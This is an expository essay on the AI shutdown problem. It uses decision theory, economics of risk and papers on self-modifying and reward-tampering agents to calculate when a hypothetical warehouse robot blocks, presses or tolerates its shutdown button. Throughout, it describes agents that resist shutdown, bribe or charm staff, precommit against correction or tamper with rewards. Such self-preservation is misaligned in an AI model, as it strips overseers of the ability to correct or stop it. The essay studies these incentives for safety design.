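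The proof works like the two equations above, with one equation for each vector and one unknown for each state. It assumes that there is a best and a worst act, whose values Baccelli sets at 1 and 0 to fix the scale. It also assumes that the number of different vectors is finite and that every state has some chance under each of them. The agent must either not mind using its influence or dislike every use of it equally, which rules out the robot that dislikes obstruction. Finally, the multipliers must be the same for every act. Baccelli thinks this last assumption is reasonable because multipliers that change from act to act have no clear interpretation, but choices can't establish that it holds. Without it, an observer could redescribe each act separately, and the original problem would return.

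With more than two states, an agent's choices may not identify its probabilities even if it has some influence over each state. Drèze and Rustichini (2000), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, say that choices identify the set of available probabilities if the set is "full-dimensional". They later explained that this means the agent believes it can influence the probability of every state. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, gives a counterexample, which applies to the robot if the staff may shut it down at either of two times. Suppose the robot can make shutdowns more or less likely, but a morning shutdown always has the same probability as an afternoon one. It can then influence all three states: off from the morning, off from the afternoon, and running all day. An observer could still say that the robot thinks afternoon shutdowns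 are three times as likely as morning ones, and that it multiplies values by 2 after a morning shutdown and by 2/3 after an afternoon one. If each shutdown originally had probability p, the new probabilities are p/2 and 3p/2, which have the same total, and every act keeps its expected utility. To rule this out, the observer would need to see the robot do something that changes the probability of one kind of shutdown relative to the other.

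### Bets, forecasts and hidden influence

When a decision theorist compares a person's values across different states, information about which state will occur can partly substitute for the person's influence over it. In 2018 Drèze described a sailor who plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm is building. He may meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or one that brings down the mast. Taking on a volunteer crew makes it less likely that a storm will bring down the mast, but doesn't affect the storm itself. Tomorrow's forecast will change how likely he thinks the storm is. A decision theorist can compare values across all three states from how the sailor would choose with and without a crew, and after different forecasts, but the crew or the forecast alone would not be enough. For simplicity, Drèze assumes that the weather office supplies the probabilities of the various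 forecasts.

A robot that can't prevent power cuts could likewise reveal something about its beliefs by how it changes its plans when the electricity company announces repairs. Drèze adds that with enough information of this kind, choices also determine the constant attached to each state, up to a constant common to all states. This claim is hard to accept when the choices are only among bets. A forecast may change the robot's estimate of a power cut, but if the robot can't affect power cuts, their overall probability is the same under every plan it could make. A bonus for being off then adds the same amount to every plan and cancels when the plans are compared. To measure the bonus, an inspector still has to let the robot affect its chance of shutdown.

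It is hard to measure someone's beliefs from their bets when they can influence the outcome. Baccelli imagines a manager who can bet on whether one of her employees will be promoted. If she stands to win $100 from the promotion, she has a reason to promote him. Similarly, suppose someone offers to have 12 parcels sorted elsewhere if the robot is off at the end of its shift, and c is 0. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 11, blocking it is worth 9 + 1.2 = 10.2, and pressing it is worth 12, so the robot presses it. The robot would have bet on its own shutdown, but an observer learns very little from this about how likely a shutdown was before the bet.

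An observer who can't see what the robot does about the button may still be able to infer its influence from its choices between bets. Baccelli shows that an agent with such influence tends to dislike hedging. Suppose the robot can secretly set the probability of shutdown anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 and cares only about parcels that other people sort as prizes. A prize of ten parcels if it is off is worth 9 to it, because it will arrange to be off with probability 0.9. Ten parcels if it is running are also worth 9, but five parcels either way are worth only 5. A robot with no influence and a fixed probability of 0.5 would value all three offers at 5. The observer can't be certain that influence is the explanation, though, because Baccelli also shows that an optimistic agent with no influence, who considers several probabilities and judges each bet by the most favourable one, behaves in exactly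 the same way.

He also objects that even when the method works, it doesn't identify what people originally wanted to know. The manager's bets may show how likely she thinks the promotion is with her recommendation and without it. But someone who wants her opinion of the employee's chances to make their own decision needs a single probability that doesn't depend on her actions. This objection is weaker for shutdown, because a designer worried about interference wants both conditional beliefs, namely how likely the robot thinks a press is if it blocks the button and how likely if it leaves the button alone.

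### Is influence necessary?

Drèze and Rustichini thought that beliefs and state-dependent values could be separated only where the agent can influence the states. Baccelli disagrees. His proof requires the probabilities to differ between acts, but it doesn't matter why they differ. They can differ because the agent influences the states, or because the agent doesn't maximise expected utility.

His main example is *maxmin expected utility*, a theory for agents who can't settle on one probability. Such an agent has a set of probabilities and judges each act by the one that makes it look worst. Suppose the robot can't touch the button and thinks the chance of shutdown could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. It judges "ten parcels if I'm running, none if I'm off" by the 0.5, which gives a value of 5. It judges "ten parcels if I'm off, none if I'm running" by the 0.1, which gives a value of 1. These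 are the same two probability vectors as when the robot could block the button, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9), so the same two equations rule out other multipliers, and the robot's set of probabilities is identifiable even though it has no influence over whether it is shut down.

This refutes the claim that influence is necessary, but it is of limited use for studying an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Baccelli agrees that such an agent's choices can't identify its beliefs unless it has influence. It is also unclear whether the maxmin robot's set of probabilities represents its beliefs. A robot may use 0.5 for one bet and 0.1 for another because it is unsure how likely a shutdown is, or because it is very cautious, and the set seems to combine the two. Baccelli regards it as a methodological failure that whether choices reveal beliefs depends on the form and even the content of those beliefs.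 The flat bonus still cancels for any robot that can't change its chance of shutdown and uses a single probability.

### What people pay to stay alive

Economists have long studied a human version of the price of blocking the button. They want to know how much people would pay to reduce their risk of dying, partly so that governments can decide how much to spend on safety. The blog *Healthcare Economist* starts from the usual formula:

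EU = (1 − p) · u_a(w) + p · u_d(w)

Here p is the probability of death in the current period, w is the person's wealth, u_a(w) is the value of that wealth if they survive, and u_d(w) is its value if they die, when it goes to their heirs. Suppose a safety device reduces p by a small amount Δ and costs m. The person gains Δ times the difference between u_a(w) and u_d(w). They also lose m pounds, whether they live or die. Writing u′ for the value of one extra pound, the most they would pay per unit of risk is

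m/Δ = [u_a(w) − u_d(w)] / [(1 − p) · u_a′(w) + p · u_d′(w)]

The numerator is the difference in level between being alive and being dead. The denominator is the average value of a pound, which only converts that difference into money. The largest number of parcels the robot would give up for its barrier has the same form. If these are parcels it would have sorted itself, it gives them up only when it is running, and the maximum is 0.4 × (10 − c)/0.9 parcels.

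Suppose an extra pound is worth 1 to a woman if she lives and 0.5 if she dies, because she cares about her heirs somewhat less than about herself. Suppose also that being alive is worth 5 million more to her than being dead, and that her risk of death is 0.01. She would then pay about £503 to reduce that risk by one in ten thousand. If she came to believe in a pleasant afterlife that made being dead worth a million more to her, regardless of how much she left behind, she would pay about £402.

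Her demand for life insurance would not change. At a fair price, a person does best to buy cover until an extra pound is worth the same to them in both states. That condition depends only on the slopes, u_a′ and u_d′, which the afterlife doesn't change. This woman wouldn't buy life insurance anyway, because a pound is worth less to her after death. She would prefer an annuity, which pays out only while she is alive. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* leaves life insurance out of its analysis on the grounds that demand for it depends on the wish to leave a bequest, not on how much people value their own safety. Drèze and Rustichini's survey draws a similar line between choice without influence, such as life insurance, and choice with influence, such as safety.

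So whether someone has a large life insurance policy is poor evidence of whether they fear death. The robot's labelling, its nearest equivalent to life insurance, is some evidence of how much the robot cares about its colleague's parcels, but no evidence of whether it would rather be on or off.

The formula's denominator also makes the woman's willingness to pay rise with her risk of death. If that risk were 0.5 instead of 0.01, an extra pound would be worth less to her on average, because she would be more likely to die and leave it to her heirs. She would therefore pay about £667 for the same reduction of one in ten thousand, although her life is worth no more to her than before. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the "dead-anyway" effect in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*. They argue that it helps explain why societies spend too much on concentrated risks, such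 as treating people who are already ill, compared with prevention. They also argue that governments should correct for it when they use willingness to pay as a guide.

*The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* objects that their explanation assumes people can't buy annuities or life insurance. When insurance markets are perfect, willingness to pay still rises with the risk for a risk-averse person who has no wish to leave a bequest, but for a different reason. A cautious person won't necessarily pay a high price for safety, either. *The Value of Risk Reduction* (2013) points out that someone who pays for protection will be worse off if the bad event happens anyway, and a cautious person may be especially reluctant to accept that. What people pay for safety therefore depends on their wealth, insurance and initial risk as well as on how much they value being alive. An inspector comparing what two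 robots would pay to block their buttons would have to allow for similar differences.

### How illness changes the value of money

Illness is easier to study than death because people can be asked about it afterwards. *Health Risk and the Value of Life* defines the value of a statistical illness as what people will pay to reduce their risk of falling ill, and treats the value of a statistical life as the special case in which the risk is death. Illness may lower a person's utility, and it may also change how much an extra pound adds to it. It isn't obvious whether the extra pound would add more or less, because a sick person may have less use for restaurants and holidays but more for taxis and help around the house.

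Viscusi and Evans (1990), in *Utility Functions That Depend on Health Status*, used a survey of chemical workers. The workers rated the risks of their jobs, read a warning label for a chemical they might have to handle, and said how much extra pay they would want to handle it. Because this pay compensates them for a higher chance of injury, it provides information about their overall utility with and without an injury, as well as the value of additional income in each case. Viscusi and Evans estimated that an injury reduces both a worker's overall utility and the value of additional income.

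In *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?*, Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2013) used a large survey that tracked older Americans' health, income and self-reported happiness over several years. If money does less good in illness, the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people should shrink as they develop chronic diseases. The researchers found that it did. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of chronic diseases was associated with a 10 to 25 per cent fall in the value of extra consumption, relative to its value to someone with no chronic disease.

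Both studies avoid the identification problem by asking people questions. The chemical workers reported how risky they thought their jobs were, so the researchers didn't have to infer both beliefs and values from the same choices. The older Americans reported their happiness directly. A strict follower of revealed preference would reject both kinds of evidence. The happiness figures also depend on the assumption that people use the scale the same way when they are ill as when they are well. If illness makes rich people more reluctant than poor people to call themselves happy, the gap in reported happiness between them will shrink even though money is worth just as much to them as before.

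## Goals that change when the agent's state changes

In Baccelli's example, a cautious Mr Smith values a sum x at x while his wife is alive and at √x if she dies. Suppose his bank will offer him, if he is widowed, either £36 for certain or an even chance of £100. As a widower he will take the £36, because √36 is 6 and half of √100 is only 5. His preference today depends on how he now values money he would receive after her death. If he values it at √x, he wants his future self to take the £36 and has no reason to interfere. If he values it as he values money now, the gamble is worth 50 and the certain sum 36, so he has a reason to write to the bank today and tell it to gamble for him.

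A robot's goals can depend on its state in two ways. It can always use a single utility function that takes the state as an argument, or it can have one goal while running normally and acquire another when someone presses the shutdown button. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a post on an online forum, calls these two goals the *on-goal* and the *off-goal*. The off-goal is presumably for the robot to shut down, along with any tools or helpers it has made.

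### One goal or two

Suppose the warehouse robot's on-goal counts parcels, and its off-goal gives 15 to a prompt shutdown and 0 to anything else. The button replaces the on-goal with the off-goal rather than cutting the power, and the robot then switches itself off.

In the morning the robot has only the on-goal, so blocking the button still scores 9 and leaving it alone scores 5. The robot prefers to avoid a press because it knows it would comply with one. Raising the off-goal's 15 to 1,500 would make no difference, since that goal doesn't influence the robot until after the press.

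An AI system can avoid a button press in subtler ways than blocking the button. A commenter on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* imagines a system whose on-goal is to make money for its owner, and which persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such a system. It is unclear whether the system has made money legitimately or bribed its owner to leave it on. Another suggestion in the comments is to inspect the system's reasoning to see whether it counted the lower chance of a press as an advantage, a drawback or a neutral side effect. The warehouse robot would count it as an advantage, because each reduction of 0.1 in the chance of a press is worth one parcel to it, whether it uses a barrier or charms the staff.

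A robot with a single goal can behave the same way. Suppose its utility function counts parcels if nobody presses the button. If someone does, the function gives 0 for stopping promptly and −5 for carrying on. This robot also scores 5 for leaving the button alone and 9 for blocking it, and it stops if the staff get past the barrier.

An inspector can tell the two robots apart by offering each one, before the button is pressed, a software patch that would keep it sorting after a press. Suppose neither robot can reach the button. The robot with two goals would give up as much as five parcels for the patch, which raises the value of its shift from 5 to 10. The robot with one goal does not want to stop itself from complying later. It would refuse the patch even if it had to give up no parcels, because an even chance of −5 would lower the value of its shift to 2.5.

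Even this test depends on what counts as an outcome. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, discuss a saver who locks her money away so that she can't spend it early. Most economists would say that her preferences change, and that she is stopping her later self from spending. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest that she may instead have one ranking throughout, which would also fit her choices. She would most like to spend little with the money locked away. Her second choice would be to spend a lot with the money available, and her last would be to have it available and resist the temptation to spend it.

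Someone could describe the robot with two goals in the same way, as always ranking "sorting when it couldn't have shut down" above "shutting down", and "shutting down" above "sorting when it could have shut down". Such a ranking is plausible for a person, since resisting temptation is unpleasant. But it is hard to see why an unused option to shut down would make sorting worse for a robot, and Broome would want a reason before counting the two kinds of sorting as different outcomes.

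### Strotz's inconsistent planner

Economists first met the problem in people's plans for saving and spending. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considers someone who chooses the best plan of consumption for a coming period and is free to reconsider it later. Written for separate days, the value of a plan on day τ is

V_τ = Σ λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t)

Here C(t) is what the person consumes on day t, u is the value of consuming it then, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away the day is. Strotz gives the example of drinking champagne next 26 September. He may care about it especially because that is his birthday, a reason that belongs in u and is as strong in January as in August. Or he may care more as the day approaches, which belongs in λ. The birthday works like a state in a single utility function, while the changing distance gives him a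 slightly different goal every day.

Strotz proves that such a person will keep to their plans only if λ falls by the same proportion with each further day, so that λ(t) = k^t for some constant k. Otherwise they may abandon a plan even though nothing unexpected has happened.

The way an agent discounts future rewards can affect shutdown even without a shutdown button. Suppose a robot can either sort ten parcels this evening or shut down for maintenance and sort fifteen extra parcels tomorrow. It gives weight 1 to the present period, 0.5 to the next and 0.4 to the one after. In the afternoon, staying on is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and maintenance is worth 0.4 × 15 = 6, so it plans to shut down. By the evening, staying on is worth 10 and maintenance only 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, so it stays on. With weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64, which fall at a constant rate, it would choose maintenance both times.

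### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

The economist Peter Hammond gave a standard example in 1976. A potential addict would most like to try a drug for a while and then stop, but once he is addicted he won't want to stop. A *naive* chooser (Lotito calls this myopic choice) assumes he will carry out his present plan, so he starts and never stops. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what he will do later and picks the best plan that he will actually follow, so he never starts. A *resolute* chooser keeps to his plan even after his preferences change, so he tries the drug and stops.

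A naive version of the two-goal robot assumes it will keep sorting after the button is pressed, so leaving the button alone, blocking it and pressing it each seem worth 10. Blocking takes time, so the robot leaves the button alone. If the staff press it, the off-goal takes over and the robot shuts down, which is close to what they want.

The robot's mistake leads it to choose badly in other situations, though. Suppose a shortcut past the button would save enough time to sort an eleventh parcel, but the robot would be certain to knock the button on the way. It takes the shortcut, expecting to sort eleven parcels, and sorts none. It also won't label parcels for its human colleague, although labelling is worthwhile when the chance of shutdown is 50%, because it doesn't expect the colleague to take over.

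The sophisticated robot is the one that blocks the button. Strotz says people who foresee their own inconsistency can respond in two ways. One is precommitment, which he illustrates with Odysseus asking his crew to bind him. Strotz chose to receive his salary over twelve months rather than nine, although he could have used the interest. The robot precommits when it blocks the button, or when it sets up a helper machine that its off-goal gives it no reason to switch off. The other is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan that one will actually follow. A robot that can't reach the button plans this way when it labels parcels.

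Strotz thinks people don't precommit more often because they are unsure what they will want or be able to choose later, so they give something up to keep their options open. A robot that was unsure whether sorting was a good idea might leave its button working for a similar reason, but a robot that was certain about its on-goal would not have that reason.

A resolute robot could plan to leave the button alone and to keep sorting if anyone presses it. This plan is worth 10 under the on-goal and needs no barrier. When someone presses the button, the robot gets a new goal but still follows the old plan, so it doesn't shut down.

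The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes several philosophers who think resolute choice can be rational. Michael Bratman holds that people should generally stick to their plans, but should also consider how they will see things at the end. This second consideration seems to count against the resolute robot, because by the end it will have the off-goal and regret having carried on.

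In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day's illness, and the money arrives before the time comes to drink it. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen think that if adopting the plan was a good choice, the person should go on to drink the toxin. Critics find this completely counter-intuitive.

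On this view, a robot that cares only about delivering parcels could rationally accept shutdown. Suppose the staff can read its plans, and give it thirty parcels to deliver if it plans to shut down when they press the button and ten if it doesn't. If there is a 50% chance of a press, planning to obey is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15 parcels, and planning to ignore the button is worth 10. If the press comes, shutting down gains the robot nothing, but it keeps to the plan that earned it the thirty parcels. It would plan differently if the staff stopped offering more parcels for planning to obey.

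### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can change their own goals. In its model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the utility function it will use at the next step. Whether the agent will want to change its function depends on how it evaluates a future in which the function is different. It can judge that future by its present function or by the later one. In either case, it can assume that it will keep acting on its present function or predict that it will act on the new one.

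Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function and ignores how changes to that function would affect its later actions. A *realistic* agent also uses its present function but predicts its later actions correctly. The table applies these definitions to the robot with two goals.

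| Agent | Goal that judges events after a press | What it assumes it will do after a press | Leave the button alone | Block it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Off-goal | Shut down | 12.5 | 10.5 | 15 |
| Ignorant | On-goal | Keep sorting | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Realistic | On-goal | Shut down | 5 | 9 | 0 |

The hedonistic robot presses its own button because a shutdown is worth 15 under its off-goal, while a shift is worth at most 10 under its on-goal. If a shutdown were worth only 5, the robot would block the button. Compensation terms, which a later section covers, are meant to keep the two values equal.

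A hedonistic agent that can choose any utility function does best to choose one that gives everything the maximum score. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to install a function that always returns 1. It then scores perfectly however badly it plays. At worst, they say, such an agent would care only about surviving to keep receiving its score, and could be hard to stop. Alternatively, it might not care whether anyone shut it down.

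The ignorant agent is the naive planner described earlier. Everitt and colleagues prove that it values a plan the same whether or not the plan changes its later behaviour, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent is the sophisticated planner. They prove that if it starts with an optimal policy, it will only adopt policies that are equally good by its original utility function. The realistic chess player does not use the bug, because it foresees that its future self would then stop trying to win.

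*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already described an agent that would not modify itself, but that agent was designed to make a change only if it brought a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues remove this requirement and show that the agent still would not modify itself, however it breaks ties. Both papers support Omohundro's argument that an intelligent system will try to preserve its goals.

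This is good news only if the original goal was right. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. If they want it to learn their values by updating the function over time, it will want to modify itself so that it stops learning.

The proof assumes that the agent's beliefs and utility functions do not depend on the modifications themselves. The theorem therefore does not cover an agent that intrinsically cares about which goal it has. Designers could make an agent penalise every modification, but Everitt and colleagues would rather not, since some modifications are useful, such as faster code that leaves behaviour almost the same.

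### When someone else changes the goal

Everitt and colleagues consider only changes that the agent makes to itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also covers changes made by the people in charge. Its main example is a grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent walks past, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles.

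The best behaviour differs across the paper's three designs. A standard agent, which maximises the reward it will receive, sets the rewards for rocks and diamonds to 1 and collects both. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function, and accounts for how changing that function would affect its later actions, avoids the user and the tiles and collects rocks. An agent that uses its current function but ignores that effect has no reason to avoid the user or tamper with the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended. The idea of ignoring the effect comes from 2016 work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on making agents safe to interrupt.

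So the naive agent is the one that lets people correct it. Whether that makes it the better design depends, according to the paper, on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Common learning methods may also differ in this respect without anyone intending it. The paper suggests that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may allow for the effect of a change, while Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will take the best next action, may ignore it.

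An agent can choose in the "ignorant" way even when it knows the facts. Everitt and colleagues note that it could accurately model how its goals will change and still leave the change out when it evaluates its options. Such a robot could know that it has an even chance of shutting down and still refuse to label parcels. It tolerates the button without placing any value on being off, because its calculation omits the loss a press would cause.

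These results need further assumptions, one being that the agent's reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives a case where this fails. An agent may want to change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then be more willing to deal with it. Similarly, suppose the staff give thirty parcels to a robot with a working button and an off-goal, and ten to any other robot. A sophisticated robot then scores 15 for leaving everything as it is and 9 for blocking the button. It still accepts shutdown for the sake of parcels, but it doesn't need to be resolute, because the off-goal will make it comply when the time comes.

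### Consistency without acceptance

A single utility function never puts a robot in conflict with its later self, however strangely the function depends on the state. Suppose the robot can't affect the probability p of a press. It plans to do a if there is a press and b if there isn't:

EU = p · u(pressed, a) + (1 − p) · u(not pressed, b)

The action a appears only in the first term, so the best choice of a is the same before and after the press, as long as p isn't zero. This holds whether the state changes the level, the scale or the order of the robot's values. Even the robot that wants more parcels while it is running and fewer once it is off can plan consistently.

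Successive goals are consistent if they rank the remaining options, including gambles, in the same order. This happens when the new utility function is the old one multiplied by a positive number, with or without an added constant. A button press that halved every value, or added 3 to all of them, would therefore cause no conflict. It would also be useless for shutdown, because an off-goal has to rank stopping above sorting ten parcels, and the on-goal ranks them the other way round.

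An agent's goals may also change without ever leading it to revise its original plan. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* calls such changing preferences "effectively consistent". Suppose the button now cuts the power as well as replacing the robot's goal. The robot can't sort anything after a press, so even the naive robot no longer plans to. Naive and sophisticated robots now both score 5 for leaving the button alone and 9 for blocking it. This removes the inconsistency, but it also removes the naive robot's reason to leave the button alone.

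A robot can also plan to comply, keep to that plan, and still interfere with the button. Suppose a single utility function counts parcels if the button isn't pressed, but assigns 4 to a prompt shutdown and 0 to carrying on if it is. The robot would stop if the staff pressed the button, as it planned to. But it prefers an uninterrupted shift, so it blocks the button. If a prompt shutdown were worth 15, it would press the button itself. Consistency determines what the robot should do after a press, but whether it wants one depends on how the value of stopping compares with the value of an uninterrupted shift.

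## Fixed bonuses and penalties for being shut down

The simplest way to make those two values equal is a *fixed bonus*. The designer adds a number c to the robot's utility if it is shut down. A negative c is a penalty. With c = 10, the warehouse robot would give up nothing to block its button, but a designer can't expect to get c exactly right and needs to know how much error is acceptable.

### The working range

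Suppose that blocking the button costs the robot 1 and that pressing it also costs 1, perhaps because each takes time. The three acts then score:

Leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c

Block it: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1c − 1 = 8 + 0.1c

Press it: c − 1

Leaving the button alone scores higher than blocking it if 5 + 0.5c is more than 8 + 0.1c, so the bonus c must be above 7.5. Leaving it alone scores higher than pressing it if 5 + 0.5c is more than c − 1, so c must also be below 12. Any bonus between 7.5 and 12 therefore makes leaving the button alone the robot's best choice. If blocking and pressing didn't each lose the robot one point, both limits would be 10. With a bonus of 10, all three acts would then score 10, so the robot would have no reason to prefer leaving the button alone to interfering with it.

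For a job worth V, the same calculation gives a range from V − 2.5 to V + 2. The designer's bonus is fixed, so it doesn't adjust when a change in V shifts the range.

| Value of the job | Bonuses that work | Leave (c = 10) | Block (c = 10) | Press (c = 10) | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.5 to 9 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 9 | Presses the button |
| 10 | 7.5 to 12 | 10 | 9 | 9 | Leaves it alone |
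| 14 | 11.5 to 16 | 12 | 12.6 | 9 | Blocks it |

The range is 4.5 wide whatever the size of the job. For a hundred-parcel job it runs from 97.5 to 102, so the designer has to estimate the job's value to within about 2 per cent.

The robot's choice also depends on how likely it thinks a press is. With c = 8 and a 0.5 chance of a press, it leaves the button alone, which scores 9 against 8.8 for blocking. If it then sees the staff walking over and raises the chance to 0.9, leaving the button alone scores 8.2 and blocking still scores 8.8. So a robot that has left the button alone until then blocks it when someone comes to press it.

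Thornley's first theorem covers the case without costs. As Thorstad presents it, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button isn't pressed will reliably prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably cause one. The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about what follows, not about what it did to the button. The costs of 1 relax that assumption, and they account for the whole range between 7.5 and 12. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem allows an agent to cause its own shutdown, since he thinks this might be desirable if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. By his standard, a robot with c above 12 fails only because it sorts no parcels.

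These sums also assume that the button matters only at the start of the shift. Suppose instead that the robot can collect a bonus of 10 at any time before it sorts the last parcel. If it sorts nine parcels and then presses the button, it ends up with 9 + 10 − 1 = 18, whereas a press first thing in the morning gives it only 10. Blocking the button in the morning now scores 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 16.2 and leaving it alone scores 14, so the robot blocks the button in the morning and presses it after sorting nine parcels.

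A very large bonus can make an AI system shut down even when it is working properly. A cautious designer might still choose one, because a robot that shuts down too often is better than one that won't shut down. Carey (2017) gives an example in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. An AI system tries to maximise a person's reward, which it infers partly from her instructions, but there is a one-in-ten chance that its reward function contains a sign error. At worst, the faulty system calculates an expected reward of 54 for a course of action that is really worth −50 to her. The sound system's expected reward is never more than 2. Both systems obey a shutdown instruction if they receive one, but the faulty system chooses a course of action in which it can't receive one. A large enough reward for shutting down would make the faulty system shut down instead, but the sound system would get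 the same reward and shut down too, so the person would gain nothing from either.

A shutdown button is for cases where the designer has misjudged what the system will pursue. In those cases, the designer has probably also misjudged how much the system expects to gain by continuing to run, and setting c requires that figure.

A fixed bonus is formally sound. It is a level-dependent utility, like the ring owner's loss, and a robot that has one can rank its options coherently and keep to its plans. But the bonus has to be the right size for the task. A compensation term is meant to adjust the size automatically by recalculating it from what the agent expects.

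### Constants and the length of an episode

A designer can give an agent a bonus for shutdown without meaning to. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward at each step and learns behaviour that earns a high total over an *episode*, one run of the task. Suppose an agent receives 1 per step and can end the episode after two steps or after five. The totals are 2 and 5, so it carries on to five. If the designer subtracts 2 from the reward for every step, the totals become −2 and −5, and the agent stops after two. The subtraction has the same effect as a bonus of 6 for stopping early, because the agent skips three steps that each now earn 2 less.

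If every episode had to last five steps, the subtraction would take 10 off every total without changing which behaviour is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the general rule that adding a constant to the reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged if, from each state, every possible course of events has the same length. Tasks that an agent can cut short or drag out, such as those of a robot with a shutdown button, often don't meet this condition.

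This has happened by accident in programs that learn by imitating demonstrations. According to *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, many of these programs incorrectly give the end of an episode a value of zero. They then prolong episodes if the rewards they have learned for all other states are positive, and end them early if those rewards are negative. Two of the tests check for this. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state, which ends the episode. It gets +1 for every step in the first test and −1 in the second, so a program biased towards stopping does badly on the first and well on the second.

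*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found the same bias in less artificial tasks. With positive rewards, the agents failed to learn any of the tasks, and every episode ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked better when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In a task called GoToDoor, negative rewards led to shorter episodes but fewer successes, because agents sometimes ended the episode without completing the task.

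Penalties for stopping are routine in training agents to control simulated movement. A simulator often ends the episode when the agent strays too far from the intended position, such as when a pendulum it is balancing starts to fall. If every reward is negative, the agent scores best by letting the pendulum fall at once. Designers prevent this with a penalty for ending or an "alive bonus" for every step before the end. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) says earlier work didn't warn enough about combining early endings with negative rewards. An incentive to keep the episode going is harmless in a simulated pendulum task. But if pressing a robot's shutdown button also ends its episode, an alive bonus gives the robot a reason to block the button.

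Sometimes nobody has chosen the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a kind of reward function that programs learn from people's comparisons of behaviour. Adding a constant to that function doesn't change how well it fits the comparisons, so the data don't determine the constant. Yet the constant can determine whether ending the task is the agent's best option. The paper's remedy is to treat a finished episode as if it continued forever in a state where the reward is always 0. The program can then learn the other rewards relative to that 0.

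### When death is worth zero

An agent can also place a value on its own death without representing death anywhere. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment but is impossible to run. AIXI assigns probabilities to what it might perceive next, and for technical reasons these may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it never perceives or does anything again. If the probabilities add up to 0.9, the agent has a 0.1 chance of dying at that step.

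The agent values an action by averaging over what it might perceive. It can't perceive death, so death adds nothing to the average. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death were a state it could never leave, with a reward of 0 at every step.

They then consider an agent of this type that already knows how its environment works. If rewards run from 0 to 1, it will never take an action that is certain to kill it at once, provided that some other action has a value above zero. If someone subtracts enough from every reward to make them all negative, it will take a fatal action as soon as one is available, even if staying alive would bring a reward of only −0.01 per step.

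Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally makes no difference to such an agent, but it does here because the value of death stays at 0 while all the other values change. A designer could avoid this by adding an explicit death state and changing its reward by the same amount as the others.

Any bonus faces a further difficulty because AIXI has to learn about its environment. Each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe, since it can never observe its own death. Its estimate of the chance of dying on its present course eventually falls to zero, whatever the real chance. If a robot learned this way, then after many shifts in which the staff might have pressed the button but didn't, it would think there was almost no chance of them pressing it. It would then ignore both the bonus for being shut down by them and the advantage of blocking them.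 It might still believe that it would die if it pressed the button, because it had never tried.

### Bonuses that leave behaviour unchanged

Engineers often add extra rewards to help a program learn faster. This practice, called *reward shaping*, can go wrong. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Klassen (2016) gives a simple numerical example in lecture slides. Every step has a reward of −1, and a step towards the goal adds 3. Going forward and back again then gives a total of 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat this forever.

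Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified the extra rewards that are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent the following amount for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay. They proved that a bonus of this form never changes which behaviour is best, and that any other addition to the rewards may do so in some environment. The bicycle's bonus did not have this form, since the rider gained 3 by going forward and didn't lose it by turning back.

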